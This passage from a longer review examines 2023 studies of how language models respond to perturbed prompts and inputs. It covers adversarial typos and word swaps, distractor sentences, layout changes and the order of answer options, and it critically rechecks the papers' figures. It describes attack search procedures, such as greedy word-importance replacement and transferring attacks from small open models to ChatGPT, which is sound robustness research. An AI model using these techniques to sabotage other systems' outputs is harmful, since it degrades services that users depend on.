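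Eight of the datasets come from GLUE, including the five that the February test was built from. The other three are CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and WNLI (whether a second sentence follows from the first, which depends on what a pronoun in the first refers to). The datasets from outside GLUE are MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), SQuAD V2 (questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable), two translation sets and a set of mathematics problems.

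For each dataset the researchers prepared ten "task-oriented" prompts, which state the task, and ten "role-oriented" prompts, which begin with something like "In the role of a sentiment analysis tool". Each had a zero-shot version and a few-shot version with three worked examples, making four types. The researchers attacked the three prompts of each type that scored best before alteration, using seven methods and producing 84 adversarial prompts for each pairing of a model with a dataset. They tested ChatGPT and two Google models on all 13 datasets, and the open models Vicuna and Llama 2 on nine, which gave 57 pairings and 4,788 adversarial prompts. GPT-4 also appears in the results but does not add to this total, because the researchers tested it on the prompts they had built against ChatGPT.

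### One change for every item

A shop might use a single instruction to sort 10,000 reviews into "positive" and "negative". If a typo in that instruction makes the model reply with a paragraph of commentary instead of one of those words, the shop may have no usable answers. Zhu and colleagues also point out that some requests, such as one for a story, consist only of an instruction.

They define the attack as a search for the change $\delta$ to the instruction $P$ that does the most damage on average:

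$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \ell\,[f(P+\delta,\ x),\,y]$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the set of allowed changes. The maximum is now outside the average, not inside it as in the formula for perturbed data, so one change has to work on the whole dataset. For any set of allowed changes to the instruction, the most damaging single change can't do more damage on average than choosing the most damaging change for each item, but it only has to be found once.

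### How the search works

For typos and word replacements, a program goes through the instruction word by word:

1. It runs the clean instruction on all the sampled items and records the accuracy.
2. It removes one word, runs all the items again and notes how much accuracy falls. After doing this for every word, it ranks the words by that loss.
3. Starting with the most important word, it tries out replacements and rejects any that break a preset limit on how far the text may change.
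4. It keeps the replacement that hurts accuracy most, then moves to the next word.

The researchers did not allow the perturbations to change words essential to the task. In the altered instructions they print, "positive" and "negative" are unchanged, as are the answer letters A to D.

Finding one adversarial prompt takes about 100 trials on average, and each trial runs the items again. With 1,000 items, that is about 100,000 answers, so the researchers used samples of at most 1,000 items from each GLUE dataset, and only 200 for ChatGPT.

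The table shows how each method changed the instruction "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to", which is followed by the type of problem.

| Level | Method | How it changes the text | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | Small typos | "instructorr", "answers" |
| Character | DeepWordBug | Small typos | "iestructor", "answex" |
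| Word | TextFooler | Near-synonyms | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" |
| Word | BertAttack | Words that fit the context | "sum" for "answer" |
| Sentence | CheckList | Adds one of 50 random strings | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" |
| Sentence | StressTest | Adds a stock phrase | adds "and false is not true" |
| Semantic | Translation | Rewrites the whole instruction | "Compute the result of" |

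For the last method, GPT-4 wrote ten versions of an instruction in each of six languages (Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean), and Google's translation service turned them into English.

The limits in step 3 are automatic. TextFooler may replace a word only if a program that represents meanings as lists of numbers gives the old and new words a similarity of at least 0.6, and the old and new sentences at least 0.84. BertAttack and TextBugger require a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. DeepWordBug instead allows up to 30 single-character edits, which is a lot for an instruction of about 85 characters like this one.

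### The losses

PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard* reports performance drop rates, so 0.18 means a model lost 18% of its score on the unperturbed prompts. Flan-T5-large has 0.8 billion parameters, Vicuna and this version of Llama 2 have 13 billion, and UL2, which Google instruction-tuned in the same way as Flan-T5, has 20 billion.

| Method | UL2 | GPT-4 | Flan-T5-large | ChatGPT | Llama 2 chat | Vicuna |
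|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| BertAttack | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| CheckList | 0.04 | -0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| StressTest | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Translation | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
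| All methods | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Replacing words lowered every model's score the most. ChatGPT's score fell by about a third with replaced words, but by only 8% with DeepWordBug's typos and 6 or 7% with an irrelevant addition. It fell by 26% with translated instructions, which is surprising for instructions in ordinary English. One possible reason is that a translated instruction may no longer contain the exact labels, so a sensible answer in other words would count as wrong.

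ChatGPT's average loss was 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Since a loss cannot exceed 1 and many must have been close to zero, a minority of prompts probably accounted for most of the total loss. Someone writing a single instruction would be more likely to see a small loss than an 18% one, with some risk of a very large one.

Averaged over models, the leaderboard figures are 0.31 and 0.33 for the two word-level methods and 0.17 for DeepWordBug. Zhu and colleagues give the word-level figure as 33% in the introduction to an early version of the paper. In the latest version, the introduction has 39% but the results still have 33%. Neither figure quite follows from the table above. Weighting each model by the number of datasets it covered gives about 37% for the two methods together, or 40% without GPT-4. The 39% may therefore date from a draft that included Llama 2 but not yet GPT-4,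 though this is a guess. The figures for individual models are more useful than an average, because some models lost 15% and others lost 82%.

Worked examples reduced the drop in performance. The average drop was 0.21 for both kinds of few-shot prompt, compared with 0.33 and 0.34 for the zero-shot kinds. Assigning a role in the prompt made little difference. The examples show which labels to use and in what form, so the model can often infer the task even when the instruction is garbled. The benefit varied a lot between datasets. On QQP, examples cut the drop from 0.43 to 0.16 for task-oriented prompts, but on WNLI the drop was 0.36 without examples and 0.37 with them.

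### What the models reacted to

Some adversarial prompts produced a wrong label and others a reply that didn't answer the question at all. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each word influenced the result. One of their two methods uses the gradient, which measures how strongly the penalty for a wrong answer would respond to a small change in the word's internal representation. If $g_j$ is the gradient for word $j$, its score is

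$$s_j=\frac{\lVert g_j\rVert-\min_i\lVert g_i\rVert}{\max_i\lVert g_i\rVert-\min_i\lVert g_i\rVert}$$

so the most influential word always gets 1 and the least influential gets 0. The other method deletes the word and measures how much the penalty changes. The authors call both of them "attention", but neither reads the attention weights inside the network. They report that the two gave similar results.

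With a clean instruction, the highest scores fell on informative words in the review, such as "lazy". When DeepWordBug changed "Determine" to "Qetermine", the high score shifted from "awful" to the misspelled word, and the model misjudged the review. A random string similarly shifted the high score away from "good". Perturbations could also help. In one item about a minnow and a duck, adding "and true is true" raised the score of the label "not_entailment", the correct answer, which the model had missed with the clean instruction.

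The authors conclude that adversarial prompts divert the model's focus. This is plausible, but the scores support it only weakly. Because the formula rescales all scores to the range from 0 to 1, one very influential typo lowers the scores of most other words, even if their influence is unchanged. "Awful" might have lost its high score without losing any of its effect. The deletion method also closely resembles the ranking in step 2 of the search. Since the search first targets words whose removal matters, it is unsurprising that the altered words matter. Computing a gradient requires access to a model's weights, so none of the gradient-based examples can come from ChatGPT or GPT-4.

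Zhu and colleagues also looked for words that make an instruction more robust. They called a prompt vulnerable if its performance fell by more than 10%, then counted the words in the vulnerable and robust groups. On CoLA, "answering" was more common in robust prompts and "answer" in vulnerable ones. On MRPC, the groups hardly differed. These counts are a poor basis for choosing between "answer" and "answering", because many other words in each prompt could be responsible.

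### Models that started from very little

Vicuna lost 69%, but its accuracy was already low. With clean instructions, it averaged 21% on film reviews (SST-2), where guessing would give 50%. A model can only do that badly if most of its replies are neither "positive" nor "negative". The researchers had dropped two other models, Cerebras-GPT and GPT-NeoX, which also scored 21% on film reviews but, unlike Vicuna, scored close to zero on several other tasks.

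Multiplying each model's clean accuracy on film reviews by its drop rate roughly gives the loss in percentage points. The result is inexact because the clean figures are averages over all the prompts, while the attacks used the best ones.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 95.9 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Flan-T5-large | 94.8 | 0.04 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 92.9 | 0.17 | 16 |
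| Llama 2 chat | 90.3 | 0.24 | 22 |
| Vicuna | 21.1 | 0.83 | 18 |

Vicuna lost about as many points as ChatGPT. Llama 2 could do this task when the instruction was clean, and its drop rate of 0.24 was the same as GPT-4's on film reviews. On QNLI, Llama 2 scored 15% with the clean instruction, again far below chance, and lost half of that with the altered one. The averages of 0.51 and 0.69 therefore combine two kinds of failure. On some tasks the model followed the clean instruction but did worse with the altered one, and on others it hardly followed either.

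ChatGPT's highest drop rate, 0.33, is a milder case. It comes from the mathematics problems, where accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points from only 13%.

### Size and training

Zhu and colleagues see no clear relation between robustness and size. The smallest model, Flan-T5-large, lost less performance than ChatGPT and far less than two models 16 times its size. But these models also differ in design, training data and fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Flan-T5-large and UL2 are the most alike, and UL2, the larger of the two, was more robust.

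The authors suspect that fine-tuning explains more. UL2 and Flan-T5 had learned from large collections of labelled tasks and ChatGPT from human feedback, while Vicuna had learned from about 70,000 conversations shared by users. That may be right, but the Google models may also have had an advantage because the Flan collection, on which Google tuned both of them, includes many GLUE tasks in a variety of wordings. A model trained on QQP can recognise the task from the two questions alone and may barely need the instruction. If ChatGPT relied on the instruction more, the test would favour the Google models without showing that they are better at reading damaged text.

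Comparing a chat-tuned model with its base model would be a cleaner test of fine-tuning, but only if the base model can do the task. Vicuna is a tuned version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. In the early version of the paper, LLaMA scored 0% on clean QQP and Vicuna 25%, so tuning helped LLaMA give usable answers there. On QNLI, however, LLaMA scored 46% and Vicuna only 28%. Drop rates calculated from such scores would be of little use for judging how tuning affects robustness, because the drop rate is undefined when the clean score is 0%.

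The clean scores also help explain the February test, in which an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 got 59% of the perturbed QQP items wrong and seemed to have given every item the same label. In the June test, Flan-T5-large, a much smaller model from the same family, scored 87% on clean QQP items. Since this family of models could do the task, the instruction or the set-up more likely caused the February errors than the perturbations did. This also helps to explain how ChatGPT could do better than Flan-T5 in February and worse in June. The June researchers tried ten wordings of each type and kept the best three, which gave every model a better chance of scoring well.

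### Whether the instructions still meant the same

"Calculate the address to the following problem" is not a mistake a typical user would make. The replacement presumably passed the similarity limits because "address" and "answer" can both mean "respond to", but as nouns they are unrelated. BertAttack's "calculate the sum" is subtler and possibly worse, since it suggests addition whatever the problem is. A model may therefore give a wrong answer even though it interpreted the altered instruction correctly.

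Zhu and colleagues asked five people whether 100 adversarial prompts meant the same as the originals. They left out prompts made by sentence-level methods, which only add text. According to the paper, people found at least 85% of the prompts acceptable, but the figure caption describes 85% as the average over all volunteers and methods, so some methods may have scored lower. An early version of the paper has "at least 70%" instead.

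The printed examples give some idea of the standard. The judges rejected a sentiment instruction that told the model to "pause between" the two labels and describe the "thoughtful" of a text. They accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", in which "answer" had replaced "question", and a grammar instruction containing "Lool", "deciRe" and "grammXatically". The grammar instruction is easy to understand beside the original, but hardly anyone would type capital letters into the middle of so many words in one sentence. A prompt can therefore keep its meaning and still be a poor imitation of a user's mistakes.

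The authors then recalculated the losses without the prompts that people had found unacceptable. For the four models in the early version, TextFooler's average fell from 0.33 to 0.29 and BertAttack's from 0.35 to 0.31, while the averages for the other methods stayed the same. Most of the word-level damage therefore remained, which is a useful answer to the objection that the whole effect comes from nonsense instructions. However, the judges saw only 100 of several thousand prompts, and removing just the ones they rejected could hardly have moved the averages by 4 points. Someone must have extended the judgement to the rest, but the appendix with the new figures doesn't explain how.

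The size of the change also gives a rough estimate of the rejected prompts' average drop rate. If they made up 15% of the word-level prompts, it must have been around 0.55, nearly twice that of the others. At 30%, it would still have been above 0.4. High drop rates are expected here because the search keeps the changes that lower performance most, and an instruction for the wrong task lowers it a great deal. The similarity limits are the only restriction on the search, and they did not exclude "address".

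### Chosen prompts and ordinary typos

A search that keeps the worst prompt it finds exaggerates the damage from typical typos, and it can also show a loss where there is no real effect. Suppose 50 random strings are harmless on average, but each happens to change a few of ChatGPT's 200 answers, some for the better and some for the worse. The worst of the 50 will still show a drop. PDR is calculated on the same items used in the search, so the procedure would not filter out a drop caused by chance.

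Choosing the three best prompts out of ten works in the same direction. ChatGPT's clean accuracy on QNLI averaged 78%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points across error-free prompts. Some of the best prompts must have scored higher partly because of the particular items in the sample. Almost any change to such a prompt, even a harmless one, would on average lower its score.

One of the paper's experiments can be used to estimate how much the selection matters. For each dataset and type of prompt, Zhu and colleagues took the most damaging prompts they had found against one model and tried them on another. They did not choose these prompts for their effect on the second model, although the prompts are still far from a random sample of typos. The first column of figures below gives the published drop rates for ChatGPT, averaged over the seven methods.

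| Prompts built against | All methods | BertAttack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT itself | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| UL2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Vicuna | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

ChatGPT's performance loss is at least two thirds smaller when the search targeted a different model. DeepWordBug typos that had badly confused another model reduced ChatGPT's performance by 1% at most on average, with some prompts doing slightly worse than the clean version and others slightly better. A developer's misspelling in an instruction is much more like the cases in the last three rows than the one in the first.

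Word replacements transferred better, especially from Flan-T5 and UL2. The altered meanings may be part of the reason, since an instruction for the wrong task should mislead any model that understands it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attackers could use small open models as surrogates for ChatGPT. The table supports that conclusion for word replacements but not for typos.

Results for other pairs of models again show how unreliable Vicuna's figures are. BertAttack prompts built against Flan-T5 gave Vicuna an average drop rate of -1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Taken literally, this means Vicuna's score more than doubled with damaged instructions. Its clean score was near zero, so a few extra correct answers are enough to produce such an increase.

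### GPT-4's borrowed prompts

GPT-4 and UL2 share the lowest average loss, 0.08, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the program tailored UL2's prompts to UL2 and GPT-4's to ChatGPT. ChatGPT lost much less on prompts tailored to other models than on prompts tailored to it, and the same is probably true of GPT-4.

It is fairer to compare GPT-4 with the other models that received ChatGPT's prompts. Averaged over the seven methods, GPT-4 lost 8%, UL2 about 2% and Flan-T5-large about 3%. The difference is greatest for BertAttack, where GPT-4 lost 27%, UL2 8% and Flan-T5-large 5%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was the least robust of the three. Prompts that work against ChatGPT may work particularly well against its successor from the same company, and two datasets, film reviews and SQuAD V2, account for about half of GPT-4's average loss. On the other eleven datasets it lost about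 5%. But the results don't establish that GPT-4 was at least as robust as UL2 either.

A software library for testing language models took the paper's old name. In *PromptBench*, the article describing the library, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) call ChatGPT and GPT-4 the most robust models. The original study contradicts this for ChatGPT, since both Google models lost less performance on average. Checking the claim for GPT-4 would require a search for perturbations run against GPT-4 itself. In June 2026, PromptBench still listed only the six models from 2023, with GPT-4's average loss unchanged at 0.08.

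## The rest of 2023: harder test items, formatting, distractors and scrambled text

The February test could not measure how much accuracy ChatGPT loses on AdvGLUE, because it had no clean sentences for comparison. *DecodingTrust* made that comparison in June 2023. Its first author, Boxin Wang, had also led the work on AdvGLUE. The team ran the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's hidden test set and on the corresponding GLUE originals.

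| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | AdvGLUE accuracy (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
| Top model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard | 92.7 | 65.8 | 26.9 |

ChatGPT lost less than half as many points as the leaderboard's top model, which supports the February claim that it was unusually robust. But it started almost 14 points lower, so the two were nearly level on the perturbed sentences. Its losses varied a lot between tasks. On film reviews it fell from 84% to 63%, losing 22 points compared with DeBERTa's 38, and on QQP it lost only 3. Replies without a usable answer rose from 1.1% to 2.1%, far too few to explain the difference.

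### Items built against chat models

AdvGLUE's sentences target BERT and RoBERTa, so they may be easier for chat models. To build AdvGLUE++, *DecodingTrust* ran five word-level search programs against Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Chat models don't score labels directly as BERT does, so the programs measured how probable each label was as a continuation of the prompt and altered words to make a wrong label the most probable. *DecodingTrust* then tested the two OpenAI models on the altered sentences.

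| Items built against | GPT-3.5 accuracy (%) | GPT-4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 67.4 | 78.2 |
| Alpaca | 49.2 | 55.6 |
| Vicuna | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| StableVicuna | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The paper reports that GPT-4 lost 32, 29 and 24 points on the three new sets. Adding each loss to the corresponding accuracy gives a clean score of 87.6% for all three sets, and the same sum for GPT-3.5 gives 79.1%. Three different sets of sentences would be very unlikely to produce identical clean scores, so the team evidently subtracted from the clean scores for AdvGLUE. The losses therefore aren't measured against clean versions of the same sentences.

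Some of the labels are also doubtful. On the QQP items built against Alpaca, GPT-4 got 23% right and GPT-3.5 got 25%. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4 had scored 92% on AdvGLUE's version of the task. Changing one word in one of two equivalent questions can easily make them no longer equivalent, so that "no" becomes the right answer. AdvGLUE used annotators to catch such items, but the section on AdvGLUE++ describes only search programs.

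Even without QQP, GPT-4 averages 57% to 66% on the three new sets, compared with 75% on AdvGLUE, so the new items are probably harder for it. Film reviews are an exception, since GPT-4 got 77% to 85% of the new ones right and 70% of the old ones.

The paper also highlights a 100% "attack success rate" for one program against GPT-3.5 on a version of MNLI. This is again an error rate, and it probably comes from very few items, because nearby figures for other programs, such as 76.92% and 81.82%, match 10 errors in 13 items and 9 in 11.

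### Ordinary typos and scrambled words

*DecodingTrust* tested ordinary noise by adding misspellings, extra spaces and similar slips to 872 film reviews. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 87.4% for GPT-3.5 and from 94.4% to 93.8% for GPT-4. On the same task, changes that a program had selected to cause errors lowered the accuracy of one of these models by 22 points.

Typos did more harm in a task that depends on details. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) showed models a table of facts and a statement, and asked whether the table supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. In one statement about who wrote a comic series, the typos were "wotte" and "comci". GPT-3.5's score fell from 68% to 51% on 300 such statements. A statement about a table may contain only one word that matches the relevant row,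 whereas a film review usually expresses its opinion several times.

The loss also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added typo-free worked examples with written-out reasoning, GPT-3.5 scored 68% on the clean statements and 63% on the misspelled ones, a loss of 5 points instead of 17. Some of the original loss was therefore probably due to a poor understanding of the task, as in the June tests, where examples also helped.

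"Concurrent" in the title means that one model has to cope with several kinds of change. Gupta and colleagues used five (typos, paraphrases, negation, altered numbers and altered places) but applied only one at a time and left combinations to future work. Negation and altered numbers or places can change the right answer. In one example, changing "over 5 years" to "over 10 years" turns a statement that the table supports into one that it contradicts. GPT-3.5's average fall from 69% to 58% therefore reflects both its robustness and its ability to notice real differences.

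Their results for RoBERTa, which they could retrain, show that robustness to one kind of change does not necessarily carry over to another. Training on 500 statements with altered numbers raised its accuracy on such statements from 67% to 85% but lowered it on statements with typos from 57% to 47%. Accuracy on clean statements also fell by 11 points, so the training may partly have taught the model to predict contradictions more often.

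The best evidence that typos themselves need not confuse a large model comes from *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), which scrambled the letters within words in news items, turning "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" into "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". The news dated from March to August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorised it. The models had to restore 418 scrambled sentences and answer 346 multiple-choice questions from scrambled evidence, with the questions and options left unscrambled.

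For the restored sentences, the researchers used edit distance (ED), the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The recovery rate is the share of that distance which the model removes:

$$\text{RR}=1-\frac{\sum_i \text{ED}(\text{original}_i,\ \text{recovered}_i)}{\sum_i \text{ED}(\text{original}_i,\ \text{scrambled}_i)}$$

(The paper's formula reverses the terms of the numerator, which would make every success negative.) GPT-4's rate was above 95% even with every letter of every word scrambled. The other models did fairly well when the first and last letters stayed in place, but much worse when those moved too.

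The score for the questions compares scrambled evidence with clean evidence and with evidence in which random letters had replaced the words:

$$\text{RPG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{scrambled}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{random letters}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{random letters}}}$$

GPT-4 scored 87.8%, which is the share it kept of the benefit from readable evidence, although Cao and colleagues describe it as the share of its original performance that it kept. The unscrambled answer options must also have helped, because Rahm was the only golfer listed whose name has the same letters as "amRh". They can't explain the restored sentences, because GPT-4 had no options for those.

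Cao and colleagues also scrambled the words of the questions in a separate set of mathematics problems, leaving the numerals alone. GPT-4's score fell from 67% to 64% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 53% to 30%. They suggest that GPT-4's ability with scrambled text could come from its size, from training on text full of errors or from training to repair damaged text, but they could not test this on a closed model.

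Scrambling changes almost all the fragments a model receives. Unfamiliar fragments had caused errors in BERT, but GPT-4 can evidently still identify the words.

### Sentences that don't belong

Extra sentences can do much more damage than misspelled words. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) ran the year's largest test of this kind, with about 116,000 items from 21 datasets. They used text-davinci-003, because ChatGPT still had no API, and applied 66 transformations from the TextFlint toolkit. They scored the same items before and after each change and averaged the results over the three best prompts for each dataset. The table gives zero-shot scores for text-davinci-003 and scores for a fine-tuned BERT, measured by F1 for the passage questions and accuracy for the other tasks.

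| Change | text-davinci-003, before and after | BERT, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Moving sentences within a passage (SQuAD) | 67.6 → 67.5 | 87.7 → 87.3 |
| Adding a distracting sentence to a passage (SQuAD) | 66.8 → 55.6 | 87.1 → 32.5 |
| Adding a sentence to a pair (MNLI) | 64.3 → 34.0 | 84.4 → 55.3 |
| Reversing opinions about other features (laptop reviews) | 82.4 → 39.6 | 85.8 → 43.5 |

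In the laptop test, the model has to judge the reviewer's opinion of one feature, such as the screen, while the transformation reverses what the review says about the other features. Text-davinci-003 did about as badly as BERT. It was much better at ignoring a distracting sentence in a passage. Giving it three worked examples raised both of its scores on that test, to 89.6 and 68.0.

The MNLI result is more extreme, since 34% is about what guessing among three labels would score. On SNLI, a similar dataset, text-davinci-003 scored almost exactly 34.1% with all three prompts, which suggests that it gave nearly every item the same label. The added sentence seems to have stopped it from doing the task.

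The abstract reports that performance on such inference tasks fell by "up to 35.74%". This matches the fall from 73.66 to 37.92 on the second MNLI set with three examples, so it is a loss of 35.74 percentage points, or 49% of the clean score. The results also include a larger loss of 37 points, from the same change on SNLI with one example.

Other transformations in the toolkit change the right answer, such as one that replaces numbers with different numbers. When Chen and colleagues applied it to pairs of equivalent sentences from MRPC, BERT's score fell from 91% to 0% because it still classified them as equivalent. Text-davinci-003's score rose from 75% to 94%. Its advantage here is in detecting a change in meaning, so averaging this result with the effects of harmless changes would hide both.

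In arithmetic problems, even one irrelevant sentence can introduce a number that looks useful. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one template-based sentence to each of 100 school mathematics problems and checked by hand that the answers stayed the same. One problem asks how much Maria spends on soap in a year if she buys an $8 bar every two months, and the added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompting method, the model applied the ten months to Maria's purchases and answered $960 instead of $48.

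The researchers made 58,052 variants and tested 4,000 of them. When the prompt included an example solved step by step, the accuracy of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on code, fell from 95.0% to 72.4%, and that of text-davinci-003 fell from 80.0% to 68.4%. The scores on the unaltered problems may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose problems that at least one prompting method could solve.

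Code-davinci-002 answered every variant correctly for only 6% of the problems. This is a worst-case accuracy over about 40 variants per problem, and even a model with an independent 98% chance of answering each variant correctly would score only 45%.

Sentences on the problem's topic lowered accuracy the most. Code-davinci-002 got 63% right with those and 81% with sentences about something else, such as a person's shoe size. The size of the number in the added sentence mattered much less. Shi and colleagues also found that a majority vote over 20 replies raised accuracy to 88%, and that at least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the variants.

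Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also reduced the accuracy of children and some adults. Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, so it is reasonable to try to use them all.

Related text can also help a model. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B was given the phrase "In Argentina, people speak the language of" to complete. Its top continuations included "love" and "football", but they shifted to "Spanish" when the phrase followed a sentence about the language of Russia. Extra text seems to pull the model towards the subject of that text, which helps when the prompt is ambiguous but does harm when the text contains a wrong number.

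### Layout and the order of options

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the wording and changed only the layout, varying the spaces, the separators, the capitals in field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", and the style of numbering. Developers usually make these choices without thinking about them.

One task asked LLaMA-2-7B to sort passages into four types of stereotype, so guessing would get 25% right. The model got 4% right when the prompt had a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 83% without the colons. The researchers took the label that the model rated most probable as its answer, so badly formatted replies can't explain the 4%.

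That is one of the worst cases. Across 53 tasks and 320 formats, the median gap between GPT-3.5's best and worst formats was 6.4 points. For a quarter of the tasks, the gap was at least 14.8 points, and the largest was 56.2. LLaMA-2-70B had a median gap of 17.1. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities for GPT-3.5, so the researchers had to check how its reply began. Its gaps may therefore include correct answers that were marked wrong because they took an unexpected form.

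The gap is the difference between the best and worst formats, not a drop from a baseline, since no format counts as the clean one. It also widens as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues found that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the gap for about 17% of tasks. Someone who picks one sensible format will usually get a score between the best and the worst.

Formatting matters more when comparing models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. In most of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. The February ranking of ten models used one instruction per task, so different punctuation could easily have reversed some of its smaller differences.

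The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is also arbitrary. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks, moving the right answer to the same letter in every question. These are the results for MMLU:

| Right answer at | GPT-3.5-turbo (%) | LLaMA-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original places | 67.2 | 53.1 |
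| A | 65.3 | 68.2 |
| B | 68.5 | 54.1 |
| C | 74.2 | 50.1 |
| D | 60.9 | 41.2 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's four scores average 67.2%, the same as its original score, and LLaMA-30B's average is within half a point of its original. Reordering therefore did not lower the models' accuracy overall. Their scores rose when the right answer moved to a letter they tended to choose and fell when it moved elsewhere. An evaluator who shuffled the options at random would see almost no drop in accuracy, although many individual answers would change.

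Zheng and colleagues tested whether models were biased toward certain letters or certain positions in the list. They first shuffled the letters, so that the top option might be labeled C, and GPT-3.5-turbo's bias hardly changed. When they removed the letters and asked for the text of the option, most of its bias disappeared and its accuracy stayed at 66.7%, so the bias was mainly toward certain letters. Some other models were also biased toward certain positions, without a regular pattern.

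In the test with letters, only the first fragment of GPT-3.5-turbo's reply counted. *Look at the Text* (2024) questions this method for newer models, which often answer in sentences. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy was 67%, so most of its replies must have begun with a letter, and the method is probably only a minor problem here.

GPT-4 had the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) used the right answers to look for the best and worst order of options for each question. On commonsense questions, GPT-4 scored 84% with the usual order, 72% with the worst orders and 95% with the best. Text-davinci-003 ranged from 48% to 91%. No ordinary user would meet these extremes across a whole test, but the 72% is informative because it is the share of questions that GPT-4 answered correctly in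 every order tried.

### Reading a word and choosing an answer

In one *DecodingTrust* example, GPT-4 changed its answer to an inference question from "no" to "yes" when "unrelated" became "uernlated". Judging by the scrambled news items, GPT-4 could almost certainly read that word, so the typo must have affected something else.

A scrambled sentence keeps nearly all of its information. The letters remain and the neighbouring words rule out most other readings, so one reconstruction is usually far more probable than any other. In a multiple-choice question, two options may be almost equally probable, and a slight preference for one option's label, such as "A", is then enough to decide the answer.

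Zheng and colleagues express this by treating the probability of choosing a letter as a product of two parts:

$$P(\text{letter } i)\ \propto\ P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter } i)\times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option at } i)$$

The first part is the probability the model gives the letter itself, and the second is the probability it gives the option's content. Suppose the content probabilities are 0.45 for the right option and 0.40 for a rival, and the letter probabilities are 0.32 for C and 0.20 for D, close to how often GPT-3.5-turbo chose those letters in a balanced test. If the right option is at D and the rival is at C, the products are 0.09 and 0.128, so the model chooses the rival. If the two options change places, the products are 0.144 and 0.08, and the model chooses the right option. With content probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, it would be right in either order.

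If this is correct, order should matter most where a model is unsure, and the results for GPT-4 broadly agree. On logical deduction, where it normally scored 92%, its score ranged from 84% with the worst order to 97% with the best. On abstract algebra, where it normally scored 57%, the range was 27% to 80%. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found a strong correlation between a model's error rate and the gap between its best and worst scores. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be right, and the answer was yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. That figure would be more informative if compared with the rate for questions with stable answers.

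The same account may explain "uernlated", and perhaps some of the effects of layout. A small change to the input slightly shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, which changes the answer only when those probabilities are close. There is less evidence for this. Sclar and colleagues could identify a prompt's format with at least 98% accuracy from LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before it answered, so the layout does affect that state, but this doesn't show how it changes the answer. A fall from 83% to 4% is also too large to be explained by a few questions where the probabilities were close.

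Irrelevant sentences work differently, at least in arithmetic, because they add material that the model can use by mistake even when it reads them perfectly.

A weaker model has close probabilities for competing answers on more questions, so it tends to look less robust even if perturbations shift its probabilities no more than they shift a stronger model's. This could explain part of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 in these tests.

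### The results side by side

The effects cannot be ranked by size because the tasks differ too much. Each arrow points from the score on clean input to the score on perturbed input, in per cent.

| Study | Perturbation | Model | Size of effect | Clean baseline reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DecodingTrust* | Ordinary misspellings and extra spaces, film reviews | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 | 88.7 → 87.4; 94.4 → 93.8 | Yes |
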